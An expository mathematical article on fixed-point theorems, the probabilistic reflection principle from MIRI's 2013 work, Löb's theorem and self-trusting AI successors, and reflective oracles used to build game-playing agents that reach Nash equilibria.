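Excluding the endpoints is enough to give every probabilistic liar a consistent probability. The agent still knows her credences to within any margin, however small. She can be unsure which side of a threshold her credence is on only when it lies exactly at that threshold. To prove that such an agent can exist, we need a fixed-point theorem related to Brouwer's that allows jumps.

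### Filling the gap at a jump

The graph of Alice's response map consists of two horizontal lines, one at height 1 for degrees of belief below 0.5 and one at height 0 for the rest. The diagonal passes between them without touching either. If we join them with a vertical line at 0.5, the graph is in one piece and the diagonal has to cross it, which it does at height 0.5.

The filled graph has many heights at 0.5, so it is the graph of a set-valued map F, which assigns each input a set of permitted outputs, rather than of an ordinary function. F(p) is {1} when p is below 0.5, {0} when p is above 0.5, and the whole interval [0, 1] when p is 0.5. A fixed point of a set-valued map is an input that lies in the set the map assigns to it, so 0.5 is a fixed point of F because it lies in F(0.5).

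Shizuo Kakutani proved the general theorem in 1941. Let K be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a finite-dimensional space, and let F assign a subset of K to each point of K. F has a fixed point if every set F(p) is non-empty and convex and F has a closed graph. The graph is closed if q is in F(p) whenever inputs pₙ converge to p and outputs qₙ in F(pₙ) converge to q.

Alice's map and two variants of it show why the theorem needs these conditions. Her original map does not have a closed graph. The inputs 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on all have output 1, so a closed graph would have to permit 1 as an output at 0.5, and hers doesn't. If we permit just 0 and 1 at 0.5, the graph is closed, but F(0.5) is not convex and there is still no fixed point. If F(p) contains only 1 up to 0.4, only 0 from 0.6, and nothing in between, there is again no fixed point, because the diagonal crosses from below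 1 to above 0 where F is empty.

Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's by approximation. If a map drops from 1 to 0 at 0.3, we can replace the drop with a steep slope from height 1 at 0.29 to height 0 at 0.31. The new map is continuous, so it has a fixed point, at about 0.3039. A slope ten times as steep has one at about 0.3004. As the slope steepens, the fixed points approach 0.3, and the closed graph guarantees that their limit is a fixed point of the filled map. In higher dimensions, we can build the continuous maps by averaging permitted outputs at nearby inputs, which is why the theorem requires the set of permitted outputs at each input to be convex.

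Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended the theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952. Applying it to an agent with a credence in every sentence of arithmetic requires this version. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also use it, for machines that make queries about one another's outputs.

Filling the gap changes the problem, however, and the change needs a justification. Alice's boss will not promote her if her degree of belief is exactly 0.5, so 0.5 is still the wrong belief for her. It would be right if he tossed a coin in that case. For sentences about an agent's own credences, another justification is that the agent may not know exactly what her credences are.

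### The reflection principle of 2013

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed this idea in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The paper came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. Yudkowsky recalls in his announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, that the group spent a week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea would fail, then found a promising one the day after the workshop was supposed to end.

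Their reflection principle requires an agent's probability assignment P to be right about its own values to within any margin. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is a symbol in the agent's language when it appears inside the quotation marks, and her actual probability assignment when it appears outside them. If P(φ) is 0.7, she is certain that it lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.69999 and 0.70001. She need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7, or that it is at least 0.7.

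One reader of the announcement asked whether an agent could satisfy the principle trivially by being certain of every claim of the form "a < P(φ) < b". A coherent agent cannot do this, because she would have to be certain both that P(φ) is below 0.5 and that it is above 0.5.

Coherence also gives the principle a counterpart in the other direction. If the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", that claim is true. This is because if P(φ) is below a, it lies between −1 and a, so the agent is certain of "−1 < P(φ) < a" and gives probability 0 to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b". The same reasoning applies if P(φ) is above b.

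The principle leaves so little room for doubt that a positive probability, however small, guarantees truth. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, she is certain that it is, and if it is below a or above b, she is certain that it is not between them. She can be unsure only when P(φ) is exactly a or exactly b. One of the paper's authors was happy to accept this limitation, and compared it to the practice of never relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers in a computer program.

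### Why such an assignment exists

The proof starts from an ordinary theory T, such as a set of axioms for arithmetic or set theory, and adds the symbol P to its language. Let K be the set of all coherent assignments for the enlarged language that give probability 1 to every axiom of T.

We can think of a coherent assignment as a mixture of models. A model is an interpretation of the language that makes every sentence either true or false. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that an assignment is coherent exactly when we can give weights to models so that the probability of each sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. To get the weights from the assignment, we build a theory at random. We go through all the sentences in order and add each one or its negation to a list, using the assignment's probabilities conditional on the list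 so far. The finished list is consistent and complete, so it has a model, and it contains φ with probability P(φ).

K is nonempty, compact and convex, as the theorem requires. If T is consistent, it has a model, and giving probability 1 to every sentence true in that model and 0 to every other sentence produces a member of K. Each assignment is an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each sentence, and a sequence of assignments converges when the probability of every sentence converges. The set of all such lists is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. The laws of coherence are equations that each involve only a few sentences, such as P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). Limits preserve these equations, so K is closed and therefore compact. Mixtures also preserve them, so K is convex.

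The set-valued map F sends an assignment Q to the set of all assignments in K that describe Q correctly: R belongs to F(Q) if R gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever a < Q(φ) < b. A fixed point of F is an assignment that describes itself correctly, as the reflection principle requires. The remaining step is to check that F satisfies Kakutani's conditions.

F(Q) is never empty. To find a member, we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as Q. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes this as Q itself providing the model. This model satisfies every claim about P that a member of F(Q) must believe. The assignment that gives 1 to the sentences true in the model and 0 to the others is therefore in F(Q).

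This step works because T does not mention P and so cannot conflict with any interpretation of it. A reader noticed that this is limiting when T is set theory, because its rule for forming sets from conditions does not cover conditions that contain P. The reader proposed allowing any axioms about P that are compatible with every coherent assignment. One author agreed that this should work but pointed out that some natural axioms would not qualify. For example, an axiom that forces the probability of some sentence to be 1/2 rules out most interpretations of P.

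F(Q) is also convex, because if two assignments are both certain of a claim, so is any mixture of them. The assignments that already satisfy the reflection principle do not form a convex set, which is a good reason to look for a fixed point among all coherent assignments instead. For example, suppose one agent gives φ probability 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and both describe themselves correctly. An equal mixture of their assignments gives φ probability 0.5, but it gives probability 0 to "0.4 < P(φ) < 0.6", because both agents give that claim probability 0.

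The proof that F has a closed graph depends on the intervals being open. Suppose assignments Qₙ converge to Q, and assignments Rₙ in F(Qₙ) converge to R. If a < Q(φ) < b, then Q(φ) is a positive distance from each endpoint, so Qₙ(φ) is also between a and b for all large enough n. For those n, Rₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", so R does too. Hence R is in F(Q).

With closed intervals, this argument fails at the endpoints. Let Qₙ(φ) be 0.3 + 1/n, which converges to 0.3. The limit lies in the closed interval from 0 to 0.3, but no Qₙ(φ) does. Each Rₙ therefore gives probability 0 to "0 ≤ P(φ) ≤ 0.3", and so does their limit, although a correct description of Q must give that statement probability 1.

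All the conditions hold, so F has a fixed point. The proof does not show how to calculate one, but *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs a limit-computable version.

### "My probability is below 0.3"

Yudkowsky illustrates the result with a probabilistic liar that has a threshold of 0.3. Let W be a sentence equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3".

By the same reasoning as for L, if P(W) were below 0.3, it would have to be 1, and if it were above 0.3, it would have to be 0. The only value left is 0.3.

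There is no contradiction at that value. She is certain that P(W) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but every open interval containing 0.3 also contains numbers on both sides of it, so she cannot infer from such certainties whether P(W) is below 0.3. Because the claim that P(W) is below 0.3 is equivalent to W, coherence requires her to give it the same probability as W, which is 0.3.

She is therefore 30% sure that her credence in W is slightly below 0.3, and 70% sure that it is not. Yudkowsky describes the 70% as the chance that it is slightly above 0.3, but the argument does not determine how she should divide that 70% between "exactly 0.3" and "slightly above 0.3".

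Every assignment in F(Q) gives W probability 1 if Q(W) is below 0.3 and probability 0 if Q(W) is above it. If Q(W) is exactly 0.3, members of F(Q) may give W any probability from 0 to 1. The agent's uncertainty about her own credence again fills the gap with a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at 0.3.

Closed intervals would exclude 0.3 as well, since she would have to be certain of "0.3 ≤ P(W) ≤ 1" and so give W probability 0. One of the authors said the group had tried closed intervals a fair amount without success.

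### "My probability is below 1"

A threshold of 1 has a more uncomfortable result, because it makes the agent certain of a false sentence. Let C be a sentence equivalent to "P(C) < 1". If P(C) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain of C, which would make P(C) equal to 1. So P(C) is 1, and C is false.

She is then certain of C, which is equivalent to the false claim that her credence in C is below 1. But she is also certain that this credence is above every rational number smaller than 1, so her error is smaller than any positive margin.

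This is why the converse of the principle cannot also hold. If every claim of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that the agent was certain of had to be true, then P(C) would have to be below 1, because she is certain that it is. But P(C) = 1. Her certainty of "a < P(φ) < b" implies only that a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. One reader described the difference by saying that the agent accepts slightly too many claims with ">" and slightly too few with "≥".

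### Numbers that no one can count to

No ordinary number is below 1 but above all of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The agent's beliefs about P(C) can all be true together only if P(C) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Arithmetic then requires a whole number larger than the reciprocal of this infinitesimal, and therefore larger than any number we could reach by counting. Logicians call models that contain such numbers nonstandard, and the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot exclude them.

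*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent assignment satisfying the reflection principle gives probability 0 to every set of standard theories. A standard theory is a complete description in which the whole numbers are the ordinary ones and P has ordinary numbers as its values. For each n, the agent is certain that P(C) lies strictly between 1 − 1/n and 1. By countable additivity, these claims are all true together with probability 1, but they are never all true in a standard theory.

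Countable additivity causes this. The same work describes weights that are only finitely additive, so one can be certain of each of infinitely many claims without being certain that all of them are true. These weights apply only to standard theories, and they give every sentence the same probability as before. The trouble therefore comes from how we combine infinitely many sentences, rather than from the probability of any one of them.

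Another reader offered an informal way to understand nonstandard values, in which the agent computes an endless sequence of approximations to her probabilities. A credence infinitesimally below 1 could then stand for a sequence such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on, which converges to 1 without reaching it.

The agent can't give positive probability to any complete description of the world either. Suppose she gives a sentence G probability 0.6, and let H be equivalent to "G is true and P(G and H) < 0.3". The argument used for W shows that "G and H" has probability exactly 0.3, so H splits G's probability into two equal parts. We can keep splitting each part in a similar way. Every complete description falls on one side of each split, so its probability must be 0.

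Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what the assignment is for. Campbell-Moore calls the result interesting but prefers her Kripke-style theory, which can keep ordinary whole numbers but gives up some laws of probability. Christiano and his colleagues keep those laws and accept infinitesimal errors. For an agent who makes practical decisions, the infinitesimal errors seem more acceptable, unless she also has to reason about an unlimited future.

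### Why she cannot believe the principle itself

The reflection principle describes the agent from outside, but we might also want her to believe it. An inner reflection principle is the same rule written in her own language: for all φ, a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1. The 2013 paper showed that a contradiction follows if an agent satisfies the outer principle and is certain that she does. More strongly, no coherent assignment that satisfies the outer principle can give positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the inner principle.

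The sentence C shows why. Let X be the claim that P is coherent and obeys the inner principle. We can repeat the argument about C inside the agent's language. If X is true and P(C) is below 1, then the inner principle and coherence make P(C) equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So X implies that P(C) = 1, which means that C is false. But the outer principle makes the agent certain of C, so she must give probability 0 to anything that implies C is false, including X.

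The conflict arises because inner and outer reasoning both lead to P(C) = 1, but the agent must believe that P(C) is slightly less than 1. Cieśliński and colleagues found a similar limit when they added introspection about certainty to their minimal system.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post worried that the agent could follow our proof that P(C) = 1 and then refute C, even though she is certain of it. Christiano answered that she cannot follow the proof, because it relies on the general principle, to which she gives probability 0. She is certain of each correct report of the form "a < P(φ) < b", but she does not believe that her reports are reliable in general.

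Suppose the inner principle requires only that if P(φ) is between a and b, then she is more than 1 − ε confident that P(φ) is between a − ε and b + ε. The outer principle then makes her certain of each instance. If she gives positive probability to "a < P(φ) < b", then P(φ) is between a and b inclusive, and so inside the wider interval. She is therefore certain that it is in the wider interval, and certain that her confidence in this is above 1 − ε. Believing all the instances as one general statement is harder. Christiano has sketched an argument that this is impossible when ε is small, but has not worked out whether the argument has loopholes.

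A different weakening replaces intervals with averages, requiring only that the agent's expected value for her own credence equal that credence. This is a much weaker kind of self-knowledge. The mixture of two agents with credences of 0.2 and 0.8 satisfies the rule because it gives φ probability 0.5 and its expected value for P(φ) is also 0.5, even though it is certain that P(φ) is nowhere near 0.5. A proposed proof shows that an agent can obey a rule of this kind, stated for her expectations of bounded quantities, and also be certain that she obeys it. The proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, with a map whose outputs must assign more probability to the rule the closer the input comes to satisfying it. A fixed point of this map must assign the rule probability 1.

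### A way round Tarski and Löb?

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presented the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. Its authors wanted an alternative both to a hierarchy of languages and to leaving sentences like the liar undefined. A language that leaves such sentences undefined has no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many non-paradoxical sentences become undefined too. But a language can contain a probability symbol that is accurate to within any margin, however small. The authors concluded that Tarski's result was in a sense "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty".

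One reader objected that the main theorem did not achieve this. The draft stated the theorem only for sentences without the symbol P, and an assignment that uses only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy that version. This was a misprint. The proof covered the whole enlarged language, where a sentence like W rules out such assignments. The reader also complained that the language has a symbol for P but no formula that defines it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later supplied such a formula, by keeping the theory T from proving much about what the formula defines.

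Another motivation was Löb's theorem, which says that a theory such as arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. Yudkowsky explains that this is a problem for an AI system that rewrites its own code or builds a successor. If the system acts only on what it can prove, it must prove that its successor's proofs will be sound. It can do this only for a successor that uses a weaker theory, so each generation would have to reason with less mathematics than the one before. The hope was that an agent that assigns probabilities could trust a successor as capable as itself.

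Yudkowsky said at the time that the result did not yet remove this obstacle, and that removing it would require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. The limit on inner reflection is a serious difficulty for the plan, because an agent who assigns probability 0 to her own general reliability has no obvious grounds for trusting a copy of herself.

Löb's theorem implies that a sentence saying "this sentence is provable" is indeed provable. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove something similar for "this sentence is probable", but the reflection principle alone does not settle that sentence's probability. With a threshold of one half, the principle allows a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1. The values 0 and 1 were already consistent before uncertainty about one's own probabilities was allowed, and allowing it adds 1/2.

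Another reader doubted that the principle constrains an agent enough for decision-making. Let D be equivalent to "P(D) < 0.1", so that P(D) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if D is false and 0 if it is true, while option B pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should choose it. But the principle appears to allow an agent who is certain that she will choose B, and who believes that D would probably be true in the infinitesimally likely case that she chose A. She then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as she predicted. A second reader had run into similar cases and thought the principle was too weak, because it puts almost no constraint on the agent's beliefs about what would follow from actions she is sure she won't take.

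Some readers questioned whether anyone needed to solve the problem in advance. One argued that a sensible AI system would refuse to rewrite itself until it knew how to do so safely. The reply was that a system this cautious would get nothing done, so people would build something else that they understood less well.

The procrastination paradox is a more direct challenge to the plan for successors. It involves an endless line of agents, each of which can press a button. They all want someone to press it, but each agent presses it unless certain that a later one will. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that a consistent set of beliefs can make every agent certain that somebody will press the button, even though nobody ever does. The paper works through the case for a related kind of reasoner and reports that Christiano's logic fails in the same way. Nonstandard numbers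 help explain how such a belief can be consistent. In a nonstandard model, the agent who presses the button can be at an infinite position in the line, even if agents 1, 2, 3 and so on never press it.

Readers disagreed about how much this matters. If the line has a last agent, that agent has nobody to rely on, and the button gets pressed. One reader thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers about infinite lines that we are unlikely to meet. Another answered that a person can see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now, so a theory that doesn't imply this fails to capture something about good reasoning. A possible remedy is to make the agents care less about later presses, so that what happens far down the line hardly affects the value of the outcome. An agent would then lose by waiting, but someone who cares equally about all future times would have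 to change her values to adopt this remedy.

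## Reflective oracles and random answers

Computer programs can create the same problem as threshold sentences. If a device predicts the output of any program, including programs that consult the device while they run, someone could write a contrary program that queries the device on whether the program's own output will be 0 or 1 and then outputs the other number. Any definite prediction about this program is wrong, so a device that always gives a definite answer cannot correctly predict every program that has access to it.

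The contrary program has to refer to itself. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, similar to the diagonal lemma, guarantees that we can write a program that uses its own source code.

More computing power does not solve the problem. If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict other programs that have one. We could arrange oracles in a hierarchy, like Tarski's languages, in which each oracle answers questions only about programs with weaker oracles. But then two programs with equally powerful oracles could not predict each other, as opponents in a game often try to do.

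In *Reflective Oracles*, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoid the contradiction by letting the device answer some questions at random. The idea grew out of a logical version in Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014). Christiano commented on that post that a version using programs might be easier for computer scientists to follow, and that he had discussed one with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2013.

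### What the oracle must answer

Unlike ordinary programs, the programs in this theory can toss a coin with any chosen rational probability of landing heads, and they can send queries to an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. Roughly, the oracle answers 1 if M's chance of outputting 1 is greater than p, and 0 if it is not.

The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every M and p, where M runs with access to the same oracle:

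- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of answering 1. The two conditions can't both apply, because M's chances of outputting 1 and 0 would then add up to more than 1.

If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the second condition means M's chance of outputting 1 is below p. The oracle then has a choice only when that chance is exactly p. If M may run forever, the oracle can have a choice over a range of values of p.

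The oracle's answers are independent, even when a program repeats a query. We can therefore describe the oracle completely by giving, for each query, the probability that the answer is 1.

A program can find another program's probabilities to any accuracy, despite the oracle's random answers at the threshold. It repeatedly halves an interval, as in the search for a fixed point of a continuous map. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle answers 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.75, so the probability lies between them. If a query hits the exact probability, the oracle may answer at random, but either answer leaves the true value at one end of the remaining interval.

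### The contrary program again

We can now write the contrary program as M, which sends the query (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

If x is below 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then answer 1 with certainty, which makes x equal to 1, a contradiction. If x is above 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so x would have to be 0, again a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition allows the oracle to answer at random. As Cole Wyeth and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

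The oracle still gives full information about M's probabilities. It answers 1 to the query (M, 0.49) and 0 to the query (M, 0.51), both with certainty. But it gives no way to know in advance what M will output on a particular run.

A threshold of 0.3 gives a program similar to Yudkowsky's sentence W. If M sends the query (M, 0.3) and outputs the opposite of the answer, then by the same reasoning M must output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. An agent who obeys the reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues also gives W probability 0.3. Her 0.3 reflects uncertainty about her own credence, while the program's is the frequency of a random event.

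This difference helps justify filling the gap in the response map. Alice's boss doesn't toss a coin at the threshold, but the oracle does, so its response map has no gap.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The contrary program involves only one query, but a reflective oracle has to answer queries about infinitely many programs, which may query it about one another. The proof in *Reflective Oracles* handles all of them at once with the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

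We describe a candidate oracle by two functions, query and eval. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is intended to be the probability that M outputs 1. Any choice of values from 0 to 1 counts as a candidate, even if the two functions are inconsistent with each other. The set of candidates is convex, and compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

The set-valued map F takes a candidate pair (query, eval) and returns all pairs (query′, eval′) that satisfy certain rules. Under these rules, query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if eval(M) is below p. If eval(M) equals p, query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

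The rule for eval′(M) depends on M's next step. We treat the contents of a program's memory as part of the program, so each step turns M into a new program. If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N). If M tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′). If M consults the oracle, the same formula applies, with r equal to the value of query for the question that M sends. If M stops with output 1 or 0, eval′(M) is that output. If it stops with anything else, eval′(M) can be any number from 0 to 1.

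At a fixed point, these rules make eval(M) describe M's behaviour correctly, in that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0. If we apply the rules repeatedly to follow M for n steps, eval(M) equals the probability that M has output 1 by then, plus a contribution from the runs that have output neither 0 nor 1. That contribution lies between zero and the total probability of those runs, so both bounds hold for the outputs M has produced within n steps. This is true for every n, so the bounds also hold in the limit.

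Both conditions in the definition follow. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then eval(M) is above p, and the rule for query′ makes the oracle answer 1. If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then eval(M) is below p, and the oracle answers 0.

We still have to check that F meets the requirements of Kakutani's theorem. F always permits at least one output, because the rules never conflict. Each value of query′ and eval′ is either fixed at a single number or free to be any number from 0 to 1. Any mixture of two permitted outputs is therefore also permitted, so the set of permitted outputs is convex.

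The set of permitted outputs is convex only because the oracle can answer at random. If the oracle had to give a fixed answer at the threshold, query′(M, p) could only be 0 or 1 there. The set would then not be convex, and the contrary program shows that there would be no fixed point.

To show that the graph is closed, we take a sequence of candidates that converges to (query, eval), with permitted outputs that converge to (query′, eval′). The rules for eval′ are equations with only sums and products of a few values, so they still hold in the limit. The argument for query′ is the same as for open intervals in the proof of the reflection principle. If eval(M) is strictly above or below p in the limit, it is on the same side for all candidates far enough along the sequence, so the required answer is the same for them and for the limit. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, every value is permitted,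 including the limit of the outputs.

A weaker oracle makes set-valued maps unnecessary. This oracle takes only a program M and answers 1 with the same probability that M outputs 1. Its answer probabilities vary continuously with M's output probabilities, so a Brouwer-type fixed-point theorem is enough to prove that it exists. A program could query this oracle many times to estimate another program's probability of outputting 1, but the estimate may not show which of two almost equal options is better. An agent that always chooses the better option needs a definite answer however small the difference is, and that answer must change discontinuously when the other option becomes better.

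### Programs that never stop

An early version of the oracle gave useful answers only about programs that stop with probability 1 no matter how the oracle behaves. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) removed this restriction by letting the oracle fill in the missing output.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise repeats the same step forever. The rule for an endless loop only requires eval of the loop to equal itself, so it can be any number from 0 to 1, and eval of the whole program can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. Between these values, the definition allows any answers, but the oracle in the proof has a single cutoff, such as 0.42, and can answer at random only there. In effect, it treats the program as if it always stopped and output 1 with probability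 0.42.

Filling in the missing output does not let the oracle determine which programs stop. If it could do this for every program with access to it, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself stop, then do the opposite. But the filled-in output is useful to a reasoner that mixes the predictions of all possible programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Some of these programs will get stuck, and there is no general way to remove them in advance. Because the oracle fills in their missing output, the mixture's probabilities still add up to 1.

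### Free answers do not make behaviour convex

Although the oracle can choose any probability at a threshold, the resulting behaviours of a program need not form a convex set. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives an example in which player A tosses a fair coin and player B asks the oracle whether A's chance of heads is above 1/2. That chance is exactly at the threshold. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query, then makes move 1 if the second answer is also 1, or move 2 if it is 0.

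An oracle that always answers 1 here makes B choose move 1 every time. An oracle that answers 1 half the time gives moves 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. An equal mixture of these behaviours would give them probabilities of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. To give move 1 a probability of 62.5%, the oracle has to answer 1 about 79% of the time, since 0.79 squared is about 0.625. But moves 2 and 3 then have probabilities of about 16.6% and 20.9%, so no oracle produces the equal mixture.

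The proof that reflective oracles exist avoids this difficulty because it follows each program one step at a time. The rules calculate eval′ from the old values of query, so a free choice in query′ is never multiplied by itself. If we applied Kakutani's theorem directly to the behaviours of whole programs, the convexity it requires could fail.

### How agents use the oracle

*Reflective Oracles* uses the oracle to build agents that choose the best action even when their surroundings contain other agents like them. An agent models the world as a program that takes an action and returns the outcome. The program can toss coins to represent uncertainty, and it can contain other agents. The agent cannot just run the program to compare actions, because those other agents might be running models of the first agent, in which case none of them would finish.

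The agent can compare its actions with one query to the oracle. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be the average values of the actions according to its model. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, sends the query (E, 1/2), and takes the action that matches the answer. If action 1 is better, E's chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2, so the oracle answers 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle answers 0. If they are equally good, either answer is acceptable.

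For example, suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the agent values these amounts at 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent can compare two of them, compare the better one with a third, and so on.

The same agents can play matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would always want to switch.

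Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, let action 1 mean heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. For player 1, heads has expected value s₂ and tails has expected value 1 − s₂, so its program E outputs 1 with probability s₂. Player 1 in effect asks whether player 2's chance of heads is above 1/2. The same calculation for player 2 gives a program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁.

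If s₂ is above 1/2, the oracle makes player 1 choose heads with certainty. Player 2 must then choose tails, so s₂ is 0, a contradiction. If s₂ is below 1/2, player 1 chooses tails, so player 2 chooses heads and s₂ is 1, again a contradiction. So s₂ is 1/2, and a similar argument shows that s₁ is also 1/2.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a choice of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Each player's program is deterministic. It makes one query and acts on the answer, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

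The game also shows why the oracle's answers have to be independent. If repeated queries always received the same answer, player 2 could send player 1's query, learn player 1's move, and choose the opposite. Player 2 would then win every time, and player 1's method would no longer be the best response.

For any finite number of players with two actions each, the players' behaviour forms a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective conditions for the queries they use to choose their actions. The players here are ordinary programs within the environment, whereas classical game theory starts with a list of players and treats them differently from the rest of the world.

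### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each has to steer to their own left or right. Each gets 1 if they choose the same direction and 0 if they crash. Each driver asks the oracle whether the other's chance of steering left is above 1/2. Three patterns are consistent: both steer left, both steer right, or each chooses at random with equal probability, in which case they crash half the time.

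The drivers' programs are the same in all three cases. Each driver takes the best action given the oracle's answer, so the oracle determines whether they avoid a crash.

Every equilibrium of a finite two-action game with rational payoffs can arise in this way. We first choose oracle answers to the players' own queries that match the equilibrium we want. These answers satisfy the reflective conditions because no player in an equilibrium can gain by switching. A stronger form of the existence theorem then lets us keep these answers and choose the rest so that the whole oracle is reflective.

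When one action is always better, the oracle has no such influence. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever that prisoner does, although both would be better off if neither betrayed the other. The two actions are never tied, so every reflective oracle makes both agents betray.

Conversely, we can construct a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers. This works for a finite collection of queries if the programs query the oracle only about that collection and each program makes a bounded number of queries. *Reflective Oracles* assigns a main player to each query (M, p). This player gets p for choosing 0 and, for choosing 1, gets the probability that M outputs 1. Its best choice is therefore the answer a reflective oracle should give.

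A main player must not supply the oracle answers that its own program M uses. If M were the contrary program and the player did supply them, choosing 1 would make M output 0 and earn the player nothing, while choosing 0 would earn 1/2. The player would always choose 0, but M would then output 1, making 1 the correct answer. The game therefore includes copy players, who supply the answers that M uses and must choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. Several copies can represent several independent answers to the same query.

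A third type of player, called an auxiliary player, keeps each copy accurate. The copy gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets 1 if it chooses 0 when the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0, or if it chooses 1 when the copy chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1. Otherwise it gets 0. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best to choose 0. The copy would then always choose 0 to match, which contradicts the assumption that it chose 1 more often. A similar argument shows that the copy can't choose 1 less often than the main player, so the two probabilities are equal in any equilibrium. For the contrary program, the game has three players, and the main player chooses 1 exactly half the time.

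This gives a more elementary proof for finite collections of queries, and any method for finding Nash equilibria can then find suitable answers.

### More than two possible outputs

The basic definition deals only with outputs of 0 and 1. Fallenstein had extended it to longer outputs by January 2015. In that version, a query concerns the probability that a program's output begins with a particular string of bits. The oracle's probability for a string such as 01 must equal the sum of its probabilities for 010 and 011, which keeps its predictions coherent. Marcello Herreshoff showed that one can build such an oracle from the single-bit kind, so the extended version is more convenient but no more powerful.

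Wyeth and colleagues extended the definition directly to any finite set of outputs in 2025. With three outputs, such as rock, paper and scissors, separate conditions on each output are not enough. For a program that never stops, they would allow the oracle to act as if each output had probability 0.9, even though these probabilities add up to 2.7.

The new definition therefore requires a cutoff for each output, and the cutoffs for each program and input must add up to 1. Let q be the cutoff for rock. When asked whether the chance of rock is above p, the oracle answers 1 if p is below q and 0 if p is above q, and may answer at random only if p equals q. The cutoff must be at least the program's actual chance of outputting rock. If the program always stops with one of the three outputs, the cutoffs equal its actual probabilities. If it sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing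 probability among the outputs.

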